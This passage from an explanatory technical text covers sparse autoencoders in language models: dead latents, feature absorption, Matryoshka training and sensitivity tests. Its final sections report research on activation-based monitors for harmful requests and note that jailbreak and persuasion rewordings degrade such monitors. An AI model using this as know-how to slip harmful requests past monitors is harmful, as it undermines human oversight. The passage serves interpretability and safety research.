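An SAE can also divide a real signal arbitrarily among latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the extremely large values that language models produce in a few dimensions, often on particular tokens. These values help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, one direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

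TopK SAEs usually reconstructed this direction from dozens of latents that each pointed only partly along it, and these latents differed between training runs. Suppose two latents have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and each has an activation of 5. They add up to (6, 0) because their second components cancel. A single latent with direction (1, 0) could produce the same vector with an activation of 6, while the pair's activations total 10. An L1 penalty therefore favours the single latent, but TopK does not penalise the size of activations.

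Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and looked at the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. The share that reappeared in another training run rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and reconstruction error barely changed. The penalty still left the signal spread across multiple latents. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to 1,307, but most now recurred across runs.

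Their other remedy was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the SAEs reconstructed the remaining activations better. This keeps a dense signal out of the sparse dictionary instead of penalising the latents that represent it, much as Sun and colleagues recommend for dense subspaces in general.

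The results apply only partly to dense latents. Latents that reconstruct the dominant direction may fire rarely, and in Llama-3.1-8B they fired almost only on the first token. The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected of the ten, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurring without correction. Massive activations therefore probably do not explain most of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B.

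Delisle and Tan's results show why deleting latents can be misleading. In the four models where they checked, removing only the part of an important latent outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage of deleting the whole latent, probably because other latents had been cancelling that part. The early pruning experiment may have had the same problem. The entropy test did not, because it removed a direction from the model's own activations rather than from an SAE's reconstruction.

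### Splitting a signal or improving a detector

Smith and colleagues worried that their quadratic-frequency penalty might only split frequent latents into rarer ones. Such splitting could do harm if, as a commenter on their post suggested, the frequent latents are basis directions for a dense subspace, in which case each would look uninterpretable alone.

One author replied that this was quite plausible. They had published the penalty because others might find the idea useful, but were not confident that it was better, and would have checked it further if they were still working on SAEs. Another reply was that dense latents need more research, which might lead either to ways of interpreting them or to better training. Rajamanoharan, who worked on the penalty, also co-wrote the study by Sun and colleagues, which presents its findings as a challenge to such penalties.

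If several JumpReLU latents share a direction, the one with the highest threshold fires only where all the others do. A single variable can therefore give at most two latents that never fire together, one for high values and one for low values. To split the variable among more latents that fire on separate tokens, the encoder has to use other information. For example, a latent for "late in the sentence" might become one for "late in a sentence of a contract" and another for "late in a sentence of a recipe". Each new latent fires less often and has a more specific description, but the model may store position the same way in both kinds of text.

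Precision and recall together can distinguish such a split from a real improvement. In each case below, four latents that each fire on 10% of tokens replace one that fires on 40%, so the firing-rate histogram changes in the same way. The figures show how well a latent detects one concept, and the four concepts in the last two rows never occur together.

| What the original latent responds to | How it splits | Precision | Recall |
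|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, present in 40% of tokens | Arbitrarily | 100% → 100% | 100% → 25% |
| Four concepts, each in 10% of tokens | One latent per concept | 25% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Four concepts, each in 10% of tokens | Arbitrarily | 25% → 25% | 100% → 25% |

Only the second row is an improvement. Precision alone would not reveal the damage in the first row.

This test would need no human labels for several known dense signals, because a program can compute a token's part of speech, its distance from the last full stop and the entropy of the model's prediction. For graded signals such as position, the test would compare correlations. If the best single latent correlated much less with sentence position after training with the penalty, but several latents together tracked it as well as before, the penalty would have split the signal.

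When signals have no labels, latents can be compared by their decoder directions and their effects on the model's predictions. Fragments of one signal should have similar directions, and adding any of these directions to the model's activations should change its predictions in much the same way, whereas separate concepts should have different effects. Neither Smith and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues, who used a similar penalty for Gemma Scope 2, report either comparison.

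## What is lost when detectors are made too selective

A penalty on firing can make a detector fire less often without making it better. At the extreme, the detector never fires, so it raises no false alarms but detects nothing. More commonly, it fires on typical examples of its concept and misses others, which keeps precision high but lowers recall.

### Dead detectors

Training can leave much of an SAE's dictionary dead. Gao and colleagues mention an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Dead latents get no gradient, so they rarely recover on their own. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists several ways to revive them. One is resampling, which periodically resets their weights towards directions where the reconstruction error is high.

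The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, called AuxK, trains dead latents on the error e = x − x̂ that the active latents leave:

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

where ê is the reconstruction of e from the highest-scoring dead latents. Training minimises L + αL_aux, typically with α = 1/32. Suppose the active latents miss chess entirely. Every text about chess then leaves an error in roughly the same direction. The dead latents that score highest on those texts turn towards that direction, and their scores on chess rise until one of them enters the top K and starts to train normally. The extra term adds only about 10% to the cost of training, because both reconstructions share the encoder's computation.

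Two studies compared SAEs with and without this loss. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) covers three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) covers text embeddings for medical search.

| SAE trained on | Dead without the loss | Dead with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61–83% | about 0% |
| Gemini embeddings, K = 64 | 29% | 0.4% |
| Gemini embeddings, K = 128 | 14% | 2% |

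Allowing more latents to fire also helps. With K = 256, only 4% of the latents for Gemini embeddings died without the auxiliary loss.

AuxK can fail if the dead latents have negative scores. A ReLU turns those scores into zeros, so the latents contribute nothing to ê and still receive no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports many such latents and replaces the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative score through. The change applies only to the auxiliary reconstruction, so the latents' ordinary activations stay the same.

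### Reviving concepts without a reconstruction error

AuxK needs a reconstruction error, which some detectors don't have. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder that reduces each token's activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second language model, the decoder, receives only these concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. They later trained it to answer questions about the first model.

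The encoder learns from the decoder's predictions. Adapting AuxK would have required running the decoder twice as often, so Huang and colleagues used a simpler loss:

L_aux = −(ε/k_aux) Σ w_i·a

Here a is an activation vector and w_i is the encoder direction of concept i. The sum covers the k_aux = 500 inactive concepts that score highest on a. A concept is inactive if it has not been among the top 16 on any of the last million tokens. The loss pushes all 500 directions towards a, with a small weight of ε = 0.0001.

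In a training run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive without this loss, while over 90% stayed active with it. Huang and colleagues also measured coverage by checking how well the best single concept identified attributes of a user, such as marital status. Between 36 and 72 million tokens, coverage fell and the auto-interpretability score levelled off without the loss, whereas both kept rising with it. Giving all encoder directions the same length did not prevent inactive concepts, and neither did starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing their number.

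This revival loss doesn't depend on what the input contains. It pushes a concept towards whatever activation the concept is closest to, and the prediction loss has to make the concept useful once it fires. Like the KL penalty in Ng's lecture notes, it can also push the detector for a rare concept to fire on other text. If a concept occurs once in two million tokens on average, even a perfect detector for it counts as inactive about 61% of the time.

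Still, one firing per million tokens is a mild requirement. The inactive classifier loss for vision networks requires far more activity, but the detectors trained with it had low recall, so keeping a detector alive doesn't ensure that it fires on most examples of its concept.

### Why sparsity rewards gaps

Feature absorption is a more systematic cause of missed inputs. It affects general concepts that are present whenever a more specific one is. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use the example of "starts with S" and the word "short". An SAE could activate one latent for each concept whenever "short" appears. It could instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive, which gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two.

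Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens start with S, and these are ten different words that each appear ten times. The table shows what happens as more of these words get their own latents.

| Words with their own latent | Firings without absorption | Firings with absorption | Recall of "starts with S" with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 90% |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 50% |
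| 10 | 200 | 100 | 0% |

Absorption lowers the L0 penalty in every row after the first, and the reduction grows with the number of specific latents. The general latent's precision stays perfect until the latent disappears, so tests that use only the inputs on which it fires would not reveal the absorption.

An L1 penalty has the same effect. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions and strength 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2 on "short", while a single latent pointing halfway between them needs only about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a place among the K active latents for another latent.

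Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations containing four concepts and an SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then changed the data so that a specific concept, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with a more general one, present in 25%. The general concept's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the specific concept, which reduced its recall to 80%. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

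### Absorption in real language models

Identifying the first letter of a word is a convenient test because the correct answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes to detect first letters from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with the best-matching latents from Gemma Scope. No SAE performed as well as the probes. The latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0.

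One latent detected "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second latent, specific to variants of "short", fired instead. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the second latent activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

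To test whether the model used this component, the researchers removed the "short" latent's contribution and measured how strongly the model still favoured S over other letters. Removing this latent had a much larger effect than removing any other, but the effect almost vanished when they first took the S direction out of the latent. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the "starts with S" detector did not activate.

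They turned this test into a metric:

absorption rate = tokens with absorption / tokens the probe classifies correctly

A token counts as a case of absorption if none of the main latents for its letter fire and a single other latent, whose direction partly matches the probe, has by far the largest effect on the spelling. The metric misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires only weakly, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the spelling information to another token by that layer.

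Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for other language models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. A stricter limit on activity can therefore make a detector worse even though it fires less, as can also happen when L0 is set too low.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by making the general latents useful on their own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries within one SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, these were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

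L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and L_aux is the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Take a simpler version with two dictionaries. The smaller one contains the "starts with S" latent, and only the larger one also contains the "short" latent. If both concepts have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, the word "short" produces these errors:

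| Latents that fire on "short" | Error of the smaller dictionary | Error of the larger dictionary | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only "short" (absorption) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In an ordinary SAE, only the larger dictionary's error counts, so absorption saves a firing without increasing the error. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the total error, so it is worthwhile only if saving that firing reduces the rest of the loss by more than 1.

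Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using an average of 40 active latents.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less accurately than BatchTopK SAEs, though at higher L0 the language model predicted text about as well from either's reconstructions. The Matryoshka SAEs were better at isolating single concepts, such as when removing gender from a classifier of professions. Their auto-interpretability scores were only comparable, as one might expect if those scores reflect little about missed inputs. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

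In a small language model trained on children's stories, for example, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but still had one that covered female names without gaps.

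The smallest dictionary in Matryoshka training has few latents for many concepts, which is the condition that causes feature hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 on SynthSAEBench, but their performance dropped at low L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that dead latents were the cause.

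*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. It measures the average of the best cosine similarities between the directions of the latents and those of the true concepts. With 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.375, BatchTopK 0.489 and TopK 0.825. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they limit activity, so the large gap between them suggests that training settings matter a great deal. The two studies also used different metrics and L0 values, and neither result settles which type of SAE is more selective on this benchmark.

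Other remedies target how latents fire across inputs. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to sparsity losses that treat each input separately, and adds a loss that encourages an SAE to choose latents consistently across a batch. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of word co-occurrence in the training text, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

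### Testing latents on similar text

The absorption metric requires a concept with known labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for missed inputs without labels or even a description of the latent. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on text similar to the text that already activates it, and measure it in four steps:

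1. Search two million tokens of text and collect 15 short excerpts that activate the latent, including the ten strongest.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for ten new texts with the same property.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
4. Compute the share of new texts on which the latent fires.

If a latent fails to fire on text written from a description, the description may be too broad. Leaving the description out of the request avoids this common ambiguity. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the latent.

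Tian and colleagues first applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most latents scored well, but of 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Chance cannot explain this, because if every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the ten texts were independent, we would expect only about two to score 0.5 or lower.

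The new texts might have lacked the property that activates the latent. To check, the researchers mixed three kinds of text: new texts that had failed to activate a latent, real excerpts that did activate it, and unrelated texts. They then asked people to compare each text with known examples. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real excerpts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

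Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with about a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller experiments on seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption may contribute to the decline, but a method designed to reduce absorption did not prevent it.

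These averages exclude latents with fewer than 15 activating excerpts and those that often stopped firing when their excerpts were shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The remaining latents are probably simpler than average, and the rarest latents, which a strict sparsity penalty might affect most, are missing.

Sensitivity also differs from recall for a human label. A latent that fires only on texts about fire engines could have perfect sensitivity, since the new texts would also be about fire engines, but it would have low recall as a detector of vehicles. A latent that fires on every text would also have perfect sensitivity, so sensitivity is informative only alongside a measure that penalises false firings.

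### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT on a practical task, recognising prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. They counted a prompt as harmful whether or not the model would refuse it.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The team made some harmful requests harder to recognise by adding jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply. They made others harmless, for example by asking how many words the request contained. A second test set drew its prompts from different sources and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that had not appeared in training.

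A dense linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activations, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the second test set. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents could fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the dense probe on the second test set.

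The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would give a probe less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on conversations helped but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

The small number of latents was only part of the problem. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, which uses all the latents, scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on the second test set. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

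The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because their latents had helped to clean the data. A latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts unusually well, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions. Without the cleaning, the dense probe might also have learned to rely on question marks.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the result and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Its latents may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. AUROC does not separate missed harmful prompts from false alarms, so the experiment does not show whether the latents were too selective or not selective enough.

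### The model's own concept

A commenter on the post questioned whether human labels are a fair test. The SAE might have found a concept that the model uses but that differs slightly from the labels, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". A dense probe is trained on the labels, so it has an advantage at reproducing them. But someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour should care about the model's version of the concept. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

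The objection is reasonable, but a slight difference between the two concepts cannot explain the results. The commenter imagined a correlation of 0.98. If half of the prompts were harmful, the concepts would disagree on about 1% of all prompts, and a perfect detector for the model's version would still have an AUROC of 0.99 on the human labels. Either the difference is much larger, or the latents also detect the model's version poorly.

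SynthSAEBench uses artificial data whose labels are the concepts that make up the activations, so there is no separate human definition to disagree with. The best SAEs still did worse than supervised probes. This suggests that SAEs can miss a model's own concepts, though we cannot infer from it how much of the gap on harmful intent comes from such misses. The "short" example is further evidence that SAEs can miss these concepts, because Gemma used the "starts with S" direction on that word although the matching latent did not activate.

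A model can also have more than one version of harmfulness. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied dense readouts, without SAEs, in 15 language models. The models refuse different prompts, so a readout that follows a model's own decisions should differ between a model that refuses a prompt and one that answers it.

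The readouts taken at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of each model's decision to refuse. Those taken just before the reply detected more of the harmful prompts, but much of what they tracked was the model's own decision. A latent could therefore match either harmfulness or refusal. The commenter's test would favour latents that track refusal, which would be of little use for catching a harmful request that the model is about to answer.

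Mishra and colleagues reworded prompts with persuasion and jailbreaks, and found that readouts taken at the end of the instruction became less accurate. Linear probes at that position did only about as well as classifiers that saw the text alone. The dense probes' nearly perfect scores in the DeepMind experiment may therefore not carry over to other kinds of rewording.
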